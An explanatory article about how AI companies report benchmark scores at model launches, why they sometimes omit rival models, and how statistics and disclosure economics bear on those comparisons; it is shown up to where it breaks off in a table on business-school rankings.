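# Comparisons with rival models at AI launches: why companies leave them out and how independent evaluators supply them

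## What is in a model launch, and what makes two scores comparable?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It answers questions, writes software and increasingly carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the companies that make the leading models, and they replace them often. In early September 2026, all four released a new one within a week.

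With each release, the company publishes its model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The company decides which benchmarks to report, which settings to use and which rival models, if any, to include. Some launches include none, so readers who want to know whose model is better may have to turn to independent evaluators, who test models they did not build and publish the results. Even on the same benchmark, two scores can come from tests run in quite different ways, and the differences mostly appear in footnotes.

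### What a company publishes on release day

The launch post is the public announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is a typical one. It covers performance, science and engineering, safety and availability, and gives a price of $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $40 per million output tokens. Launch posts also tend to include praise from customers with early access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post for the model it released in September 2026, quotes executives at a legal software firm and a trading firm, and ends with several pages of benchmark tables and 17 footnotes.

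A system card accompanies the post and is a much longer technical document with the full capability and safety tests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put one benchmark table in the post and referred readers to the system card for the rest. Google and Meta also publish separate notes on how they ran their evaluations.

These documents reach different people at different speeds. Journalists work from the launch post. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported "record-high benchmarks" for the technology site VentureBeat less than an hour after the announcement. Fewer people read the system card, and they get to it later. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through its charts a week after the launch. Most other people probably see a chart or a sentence on social media, where qualifications get lost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable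 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reproduces two versions of one claim about a robot-control benchmark. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.2 beat other frontier models "that were run on the same harness". On social media, it wrote only that the model beat "other models".

### From task set to score

Before publishing a score, an evaluator has to settle several things, including the harness, which is the software around the model during a test.

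An evaluator first chooses the tasks. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many companies, combines nine benchmarks into a composite index, a single number for each model. The smallest benchmark has 40 physics problems and the largest has 3,000 factual questions. Evaluators sometimes edit the tasks too. Meta reports in its notes on the Muse Spark model that it repaired faulty tests for three problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

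Then the model needs instructions. For FrontierCode, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says it did not tune the message for the benchmark, and the message resembles one its coding product already uses. Still, the message describes fairly closely what FrontierCode rewards.

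The harness matters most on agentic benchmarks, where the model works through many steps with tools. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) lists what the harness controls: the tools, what the model keeps in memory, time and token budgets, retries, and the response to server failures. He cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. A single limit can have as large a proportional effect on a score. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% when the harness stopped it after 300 turns, and 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer limits.

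Reasoning effort controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. OpenAI's developer documentation, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five levels, from low to max. Artificial Analysis treats them as five separate entries, with costs per task ranging from $1.42 at the lowest level to $6.24 at the highest. OpenAI's launch tables show the best score at any effort level, so a buyer who uses a cheaper setting may get weaker performance than the tables show.

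The last step is grading. Some benchmarks run automatic tests on the model's code, while others use a second model to judge the work against a checklist. Grading rules can be strict. In Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench, which tests office work across business software, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail, even if it finishes the job.

### One attempt, a vote, or the best of several

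Under single-attempt scoring, which researchers write as pass@1, the score is the share of tasks the model gets right on one try. An evaluator may repeat the test and average the results, as Meta did with 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging reduces random variation without systematically raising or lowering the score. In majority voting, by contrast, the model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. Best-of-several scoring, or pass@k, counts a task as solved if any one of k attempts succeeds. Meta uses pass@5 for ZeroBench, an image-understanding test, because that benchmark's own leaderboard does.

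The choice can affect scores more than any real difference between models. A model with a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right on each independent try scores 60% on single attempts, about 68% with a majority vote over five tries, and 99% with best-of-five (1 − 0.4⁵). Tossing a coin would score 97% under best-of-five, so that method only makes sense where guesses are very unlikely to be right. Voting can also lower a score, from 40% to 32% if the chance per try is 40%.

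OpenAI's Astra post reports one-attempt and four-attempt scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every task were equally hard for Sol and its attempts were independent, it would have solved about 96% within four, so extra attempts evidently hardly help it on a block of the tasks. Even so, comparing Sol's four-attempt score with a rival's single-attempt score would give Sol an unfair advantage of almost 13 points.

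### Where the rivals' numbers come from

The simplest launch table includes no rival models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card, for instance, gives safety results only as changes from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind ran both models, presumably in the same way, so the comparison may well be sound, but it measures only the company's own progress.

More often, in the big launches of 2026, companies include some rivals and leave out others. OpenAI's Astra tables have columns for three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out days earlier. Of the 40 rows, 13 have no score for any rival, and only eight have a score for Gemini.

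A filled cell may hold a score the company copied. According to Marie, Google states that its figures for other companies' models are results published by the models' own makers unless it notes otherwise; for some benchmarks it used public leaderboards. Meta drew on a similar mix. OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeats three Claude scores exactly as Anthropic had printed them. Marie accepts reuse as such, and he is right that it can be fairer than running a competitor's model badly. He objects to the new model getting a fresh run, the latest harness and the highest effort while its rivals may get whatever score was already available.

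The company can also test rival models itself. OpenAI did so on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, where it ran all the Claude models and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. Google (2026) also computed every model's results for one long-context test in May 2026. This gives the company control over the conditions, but it also makes the company responsible for getting the best results from competing models it did not build.

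Finally, a company can reprint an independent evaluator's result. OpenAI included Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored 61.2 and all three Claude models scored higher, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7, although the same post opens by calling Astra the world's most intelligent model. A reprinted score needs to be cited with the version of the index. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests that make up its index, so its *GPT-6 Astra* page now gives 57 for the same model.

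One table can mix several of these sources, and the results do not always agree. These are scores, in percent, that three companies published in their launch material for the same two models, as Marie and OpenAI report them:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 75.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
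| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6 | 18.1 | 46.7 |

OpenAI's footnotes explain part of the difference in the first row. Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading, whereas OpenAI used scores obtained under the benchmark's official settings, on a subset that works offline. In the AutomationBench rows, Meta's figures are roughly double the others, but Opus 5 is ahead of Sol in all three columns. The ranking is therefore the same whichever column the reader uses, but comparing a score in one column with a score in another would be badly misleading.

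Even the model name at the top of a column can mislead. On two benchmarks, the scores OpenAI lists under "Fable" are for Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% and Fable 5 at 84.3%. Fable scores lower because its safeguards sometimes switch a task to a weaker model partway through.

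One way to make scores more comparable is to run every model in the same harness, as OpenAI did for a comparison of computer-use safety. But a common harness may suit one model better than another, and few customers use it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) instead tests each model on coding in its maker's own product, with Astra scoring 67 in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 scoring 70 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Buyers learn more about what they would get this way, but researchers learn less about the models because the products differ as well. Both designs seem defensible to me in principle, provided the evaluator states which one it used.

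### The same test under two methods: GPT-4o

Even a difference in prompting can make two scores less comparable. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, then the standard benchmark, which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Chan found in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, while the rival models listed beside it had answered without doing so. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested with the rivals' method.

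The strongest rival, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 86.8%, so the published lead was 1.9 points and the like-for-like lead was 0.4. OpenAI's caption disclosed the step-by-step prompting, but a reader could easily miss that the other models were tested without it.

Chan found a different mismatch in Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 a few months earlier. Anthropic had compared Opus with the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. By then OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan could find scores for both. He doubted the mismatch was deliberate, and from his own use he still thought Opus was slightly better.

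### How big a gap has to be

Even if two evaluators use identical methods, their scores contain random error, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. The standard error is the typical size of that error. For a score p on n questions, with one attempt at each, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that gets 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

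When two models' scores each have a standard error of that size, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or about 4 points. By the usual convention, a gap is considered distinguishable from chance when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 7.8 points here. Scores of 80% and 88% are far enough apart to meet that threshold. Scores of 80% and 83% are not, since two equally good models would differ by at least 3 points nearly half the time.

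The threshold depends heavily on the number of questions. For scores near 80%, using the sizes of some of the benchmarks in Artificial Analysis' index alongside the 200-question example:

| Questions | Standard error of one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 points | 17.5 points |
| 66 | 4.9 points | 13.6 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |
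| 3,000 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

The 66-task benchmark is Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. By this calculation, the 2.1-point lead is almost no evidence that Astra is better. Repeating each task three times, as Artificial Analysis does, reduces the effect of luck within a run but cannot make up for having only 66 tasks.

The table somewhat overstates the uncertainty when both models answer the same questions, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the gap. Suppose one model gets 160 of 200 questions right and the other gets 170. If their results differ on 20 questions, with the higher-scoring model right on 15 and the other right on 5, the standard error of the gap falls to 2.2 points, and the 5-point lead becomes distinguishable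 from chance. This calculation requires question-by-question results, but a launch table gives only totals.

Reporting a model's best score across effort levels has the opposite effect. If effort made no difference on a 200-question test, picking the highest of five runs could add about 3 points through luck alone. The true bonus is probably smaller, because effort usually does make a difference, but a rival with only one published run gets no such bonus.

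Standard errors don't account for differences in test method. MMLU is so large that the standard error of a score near 87% is under 0.3 points. With the same method for both models, GPT-4o led Claude 3 Opus by 0.4 points, which is about one standard error of the gap and too small to be a clear lead. The published lead, which compared scores from different methods, was 1.9 points, or about five standard errors, and would have passed the usual tests of statistical significance.

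## How often do launches leave rivals out?

No single percentage can show how often launches leave rivals out, because a company may omit them from one page and include them on another, or name a few and skip the strongest. Researchers have recorded which benchmarks companies reported throughout 2025, but checking whether companies compared their models with rivals' requires reading each launch.

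### Which benchmarks companies reported in 2025

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 11 developers, of which seven are American or European (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers read only press releases and company blogs, not system cards or technical papers, because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public.

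The announcements mention 231 different benchmarks, most of which only one developer used:

| Developers reporting the benchmark | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 or more | 17 | 7.4% |

So only 17 benchmarks reached more than half of the developers, and 89 of the 231 (38.5%) appeared in a single release.

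The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If companies chose benchmarks independently for each announcement, two random announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time (0.468²) and both include the tenth benchmark 6% of the time. Companies tend to reuse their own favorites, so announcements from two different companies probably overlap even less.

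The overlap in benchmarks is even lower between some groups of developers. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the most popular benchmark among Western developers but the eighth most popular among Chinese ones. MMMU, which tests questions that come with images, ranked second in the West and thirtieth in China. Someone choosing between a Chinese model and an American one therefore has fewer results to compare than the overall shares suggest.

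Even when two companies report the same benchmark, a reader may not notice, because the companies may categorize it differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from coding to "cost-efficient intelligence".

Companies also write some of the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own model. OpenAI reported 10 of its own. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025, so the practice seems to be growing. A company's benchmark can still become widely used. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was the eighth most popular benchmark in the dataset.

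Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in launch announcements now work less as standard measurements and more as "flexible narrative devices". I would not attribute all of the fragmentation to marketing. In 2025, companies began promoting their models as agents that carry out long tasks, and they needed new tests for that. All 12 strategic-planning benchmarks in the dataset came out that year, and a new benchmark starts with few users whatever the motives for reporting it.

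Of the 139 releases, 104 are open-weight or fully open-source models and only 35 are closed, meaning their developers keep the trained parameters private. Among the benchmarks reported for closed models, 23.7% appeared in just one closed release, compared with 39.3% for open-weight models. So the big commercial launches that most people hear about are probably somewhat easier to compare than the headline figures suggest.

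### Shared benchmarks and named rivals

None of the dataset's 44 fields records whether an announcement included another company's model. However, 27 of the 139 releases came with no benchmarks, so at least about one in five left out benchmark comparisons with rivals. This minimum is approximate because the releases counted include base models that an announcement mentioned only in passing.

In the remaining cases, a company's choice of benchmarks is a poor guide to whether it includes rivals. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 included seven of the 15 most popular benchmarks in the dataset, but its detailed results table had no rivals. Readers could look up rivals' scores in other companies' announcements, though the test methods might differ. Thirteen months later, OpenAI included a rival, Claude Fable 5, when it tested GPT-6 Astra on a private set of design tasks, but nobody outside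 OpenAI can check those scores.

Readers can fill in the missing columns only while companies keep using the same tests. Of those 15 popular benchmarks from 2025, only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam appear among the 40 rows of the Astra tables. Companies have good reasons to retire old tests, since Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and the older GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94.6%. But this leaves very few shared scores for comparing models released a year apart.

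### GPT-5 against its own family

OpenAI published two long posts about GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The general one, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), announced a new state of the art in mathematics, coding, image understanding and health, implying that GPT-5 beat every rival, but its running text names only OpenAI models. The post for programmers, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), ends with a 29-row table whose eight columns are all OpenAI models.

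OpenAI was willing to publish results where another model beat GPT-5, which happened in four of the table's 29 rows. The older o3, for instance, scored 64.8% to GPT-5's 62.6% on a test of airline customer service. But the better model was always another of OpenAI's own, so readers couldn't learn from the table where a competitor was ahead.

The developer post's information about rivals comes from customers and other people's research. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, said GPT-5 had half the tool-calling error rate of "other frontier models", without naming them. OpenAI also noted that GPT-5 scored 97% on another customer-service test, on which no model had scored above 49% when the company Sierra published it two months earlier. This is the closest the post comes to an outside comparison, but it leaves out which model scored 49% and how the best rival would have done in August.

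The best-known number from the launch was GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. OpenAI left out 23 of the problems because their reference solutions did not run reliably on its systems, and it listed all 23. GPT-5's score on the full set would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all of them and about 76.1% if it had solved them all.

That range matters because the nearest rival was close. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 problems. To beat that, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 16 of the 23 missing problems, and at its usual rate it would have solved 17. OpenAI gave a technical reason for dropping the problems, unrelated to their difficulty, so the omission looks defensible for measuring progress from o3 to GPT-5. But a score on the reduced set is a poor basis for claiming the world record. The standard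 error on 477 problems is about 2 points, so even with identical problem sets, a lead of 0.4 points would not have shown that GPT-5 was better.

OpenAI disclosed two smaller choices that would also have complicated a comparison. It gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt on SWE-bench Verified telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt did not help o3. On MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation, it replaced the standard grading model with one it found more accurate. That may well have made the scores more accurate, but it also made them unsuitable for comparison with scores that other companies had obtained with the standard grader.

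The launch presentation also became notorious for a bar chart in which the bar for GPT-5's 52.8% without extended reasoning was taller than the bar for o3's 69.1%. This drawing error didn't involve competitors, since the chart contained only OpenAI models, but critics could easily cite it as an example of a company being careless with its own numbers.

### Rivals for the press, and rivals of one kind

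In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, by most accounts in response to Google's Gemini 3. Ars Technica, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, found it odd that the promotional website had no benchmark comparing the two models. OpenAI's post focused on improvements over its earlier models and on GDPval, its new test of professional work in 44 occupations. However, OpenAI showed journalists some scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at the press briefing.

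I think this case is more revealing than GPT-5. OpenAI may have had no rival scores it trusted for the GPT-5 launch, but for GPT-5.2 it had scores good enough to show to reporters and chose not to show them to customers. A count based only on launch posts will therefore overstate how often companies keep quiet about rivals.

Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Readers on the forum Hacker News complained that every chart showed only OpenAI models, but one of them linked to an OpenAI post on the social network X that included two rivals. If they were right, OpenAI shared a comparison on X that it left out of the announcement on its website.

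The French company Mistral took a third approach when it released Mistral 3, a family of open-weight models, in December 2025. It compared its largest model with DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models from China, but not with any closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This comparison suits a bank that has to run the model on its own servers, since it can't download GPT-5 or Claude. A buyer who is free to use any model can see which of these open-weight models leads, but not how far they trail the closed ones.

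### Flagship launches in 2026

By mid-2026, companies were naming rivals in launches of this size. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it reported a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software engineering test, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*. A month later, OpenAI's table for GPT-5.6 Sol showed Claude models scoring higher on the same benchmark. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work.

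The launches with known comparisons line up as follows:

| Launch | Rivals in the launch material |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | None in the 29-row developer table |
| Mistral 3 (December 2025) | Open-weight models only |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | No Gemini 3 on the website; Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at the press briefing |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
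| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 27 of 40 rows |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Other frontier models, on at least one robot-control benchmark |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2, on at least one benchmark |

Seven launches by three companies are far too few to estimate an industry-wide rate. All seven were also prominent, and a company may put less effort into comparisons for a small or cheap model. The table doesn't cover the latest flagships from Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers, though Google and Meta also published rivals' scores in 2026, as the conflicting figures for Claude Opus 5 and the reused scores described earlier show.

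Within those limits, the claim that companies "often" omit rivals fits OpenAI's web pages from the second half of 2025 quite well, but it doesn't fit the flagship launches of 2026. Partial omission, where a company shows some rivals on some tests, is still common, and it is harder for readers to spot than a table with no competitors.

### Row by row: GPT-6 Astra

Expectations for Astra were high. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and suggested that people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch post has unusually full tables, so it is possible to count exactly where OpenAI let rivals in:

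| Area | Rows | Rows with a rival | Rows where a rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Professional work | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Coding | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Academic | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Science and health | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Alignment | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Long context | 2 | 0 | – |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 27 | 5 |

Of the 27 rows with a rival, Astra leads on 21, ties on one and loses five.

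The gaps are concentrated in a few areas. Every coding row includes a rival, but only one of six rows does for alignment (how reliably the model does what its users intend). That row covers a test of safety during computer use, on which Astra had a failure rate of 2.4% and the best Claude model 9.5%. OpenAI calls Astra the world's most aligned model, but the tables' only alignment comparison with competitors is this test, which OpenAI designed and ran.

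OpenAI says it left two Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. This does not explain why Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also have no scores on those benchmarks.

The choice of rival model matters too. Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Claude model in the tables, has a score in only 17 of the 27 rows. The other ten compare Astra with Fable 5, Opus 5 or both. Astra leads in nine of those ten, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where it scored 99.9% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The tables don't show how Fable 5.1 would have done. Gemini is missing far more often, and Google's only entry is a model from its lighter Flash line.

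For more than half of the 27 rows in its table, OpenAI doesn't say in its footnotes whether it ran the rival models itself or copied their scores. The footnotes do explain how the Claude scores on a handful of rows were obtained or adjusted. For example, the Claude scores on BenchCAD, which tests engineering design, reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic had described in its system card.

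OpenAI deserves some credit for including the five losses, because it could have dropped those rows. Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by large margins on two of them, 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 4.5 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The other three losses are small, at 1.1 points on Artificial Analysis's coding index and 0.4 and 0.2 points on two versions of FrontierCode. Three of Astra's wins are also by less than a point, so it is fair to treat about six rows as roughly level.

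All five losses came on benchmarks that outsiders run or that rivals had already reported, so hiding them would have achieved little. OpenAI also included a Claude model in four of its internal benchmarks, and Astra leads on all four. OpenAI may write tests for the abilities it has worked hardest on, or it may have chosen to publish the internal tests that came out well. Readers can't tell which from the launch post, because they wouldn't notice if OpenAI left out a benchmark that nobody outside the company knew about.

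The running text gives a more one-sided impression than the tables. Above the tables, OpenAI compares Astra only with its own GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the text gives Astra's score of 100% and Sol's 78.5%, but Opus 5's 70% appears only in the tables. Readers who stop before the tables can see how much OpenAI's models have improved in a few months, but they learn almost nothing specific about Anthropic's or Google's.

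A companion post about professional work is even more selective. In it, OpenAI announces a new record of 74% on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. In the full table, Astra leads narrowly with 74.1%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%. The post also cites the Artificial Analysis index, where Astra had one of its clearest losses, scoring below all three Claude models. This time OpenAI cites the index for cost instead of score, saying its models offer most of the best available combinations of price and performance. That can be true even though the Claude models scored higher.

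OpenAI again compared costs when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, this time alongside scores. It reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI added that Fable's score came from the benchmark's leaderboard and excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The two scores may therefore cover slightly different sets of tasks, and it isn't obvious which model that favors.

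OpenAI had at least chosen the strongest available rival for its comparison. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published the same day, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. On individual tests, GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 in building interactive 3D scenes and in robotics but trailed it in physics reasoning and factual knowledge, so either model's maker could have published an accurate table in which its own model came first in every row.

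## What does a company gain by not naming rivals?

If a company can usually find an accurate table that puts its own model first, it seems odd to publish one without rivals. A lead that customers can see ought to sell better than one they have to take on trust. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the more general question of when sellers who know how good their product is will withhold that information. They first concluded that sellers would almost never do so. Later work explains why many do, and some of it applies to AI launches.

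### Why silence should give a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the basic argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can leave the label blank or vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. A seller who understands this does best by writing the true number.

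The same thing happens step by step with many sellers whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, if buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. When every seller is silent, buyers expect 50, so all sellers above 50 do better by disclosing. Only the bottom half then stay silent, so buyers expect 25 from them. Sellers between 25 and 50 disclose next, and the expectation drops to 12.5. After ten rounds of this process, which economists call unravelling, only sellers with a quality below 0.1 are still silent.

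Grossman thought the result fairly obvious where many sellers compete. He was more interested in a monopolist with a new product, who will never see the buyer again and so has a strong incentive to mislead. Even this seller discloses everything if buyers are rational. Governments that punish lying would then have little need to require disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything missing is very unfavorable, and the salesman then reveals everything. But this result requires that buyers can tell when something is missing. Readers of a launch post can see that a well-known rival has no score on a public benchmark, but they can't tell whether the company privately ran another benchmark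 and then dropped it.

### When keeping quiet pays

Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs money. Suppose disclosure costs c and only sellers with quality above t disclose. Silent sellers then have qualities from 0 to t, so buyers expect t/2 from them. A seller at the cut-off t earns t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. That seller must be indifferent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 10, sellers with quality below 20, the bottom fifth, stay silent.

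Society may not gain much from the disclosure that remains. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal. He recommended subsidizing sales without disclosure, though he warned that his results seemed to depend on sellers being unable to misrepresent their products. In the example, the top 80% of sellers each spend 10 on disclosure, but the average price across all sellers is 50 with or without it, so the spending only changes which sellers get the money. Comparisons of AI models are probably more useful than the disclosure in this example, because buyers can use them to pick a model that suits their work.

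Silence can also pay when disclosure is free but some buyers are too trusting. Suppose a share s of buyers read nothing into silence and expect average quality, 50, while the rest work out that silent sellers average t/2. If a silent seller earns the average of what the two groups would pay, the seller at the cut-off is indifferent when

t = 50s + (1 − s)t/2.

Collecting the t terms gives t(1 + s)/2 = 50s, so sellers below t = 100s/(1 + s) stay silent, where s is the share of buyers who are too trusting. If half of buyers are too trusting, the bottom third of sellers stay silent. Even if all buyers are, sellers above 50 still disclose, because buyers would otherwise expect 50.

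A third possibility needs no gullible buyers at all. Some sellers may have nothing to disclose, because they never ran the test, and buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who are hiding a bad result. Let p be the share of sellers without a result. Silent sellers are then a mixture of that group, whose quality averages 50, and sellers who know that their quality is below t, who average t/2. The seller at the cut-off is indifferent when the average of the mixture equals t:

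[50p + (1 − p)(t/100)(t/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(t/100)] = t.

This simplifies to (1 − p)t² + 200pt − 10,000p = 0, and the positive solution is t = 100√p/(1 + √p). If a quarter of sellers have no result, the bottom third of those who do have one can hide among them. A small amount of honest ignorance gives more cover than the same amount of gullibility:

| Value of s or p | Silent sellers if a share s of buyers are too trusting | Silent sellers, among those with a result, if a share p have none |
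|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 24% |
| 25% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |

At a launch, quality could be measured as the new model's lead over its strongest rival, ranging from -10 to 10 points. If half of readers assume that a model without a comparison is level with its rivals, the company gains by leaving the rival out only when its model trails by more than 3.3 points. If its model trails by less, the company should publish the comparison, because the more skeptical readers would otherwise assume a larger deficit.

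### Do people treat missing information as bad news?

The benefit of not naming rivals depends on how people interpret the omission. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied how people interpret silence in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender provided. The researchers also asked players in both roles what they believed, to check whether mistakes came from wrong beliefs or from something else.

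Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, contrary to the prediction of full unravelling. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a sensible response to how receivers behaved.

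Readers of a launch post are probably in a worse position than these receivers, who knew that a sender had made a choice. Someone looking at a chart of five OpenAI models may never think about the rivals it leaves out. A software company that tries several models on its own code soon finds out whether a launch misled it, but a casual user of one chatbot may never find out. The experiment supports a value of s above zero, but it doesn't justify applying a precise figure to AI customers.

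Business school rankings also offer some evidence from a real market. In *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, Moos (2026) describes using data on where people sent their scores from the GMAT, an admissions test, to measure how rankings and accreditations affect interest in business schools. According to Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026), prospective students can read a school's absence from a ranking as neutral, and a lower-status school sometimes benefits when its weaknesses go unexamined. The comparison is imperfect because schools don't write the rankings, while a company writes its own table, but applicants seem far from assuming the worst about a missing school.

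### What business schools put on their websites

Business schools make much the same choice as AI companies, and there are more of them to study. Outsiders publish rankings of the schools, and each school decides what to show on its own website. For *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2015) visited the websites of 240 American MBA programs in spring 2012 and recorded which rankings each one mentioned on its home page, graduate page and MBA page.

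Overall, 65% of schools mentioned at least one ranking. The shares by position in the best-known ranking, from the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, follow from the study's regression estimates:

| *U.S. News* position | Mention any ranking | Mention AACSB accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 40% | 7% |
| 26–50 | 88% | 21% |
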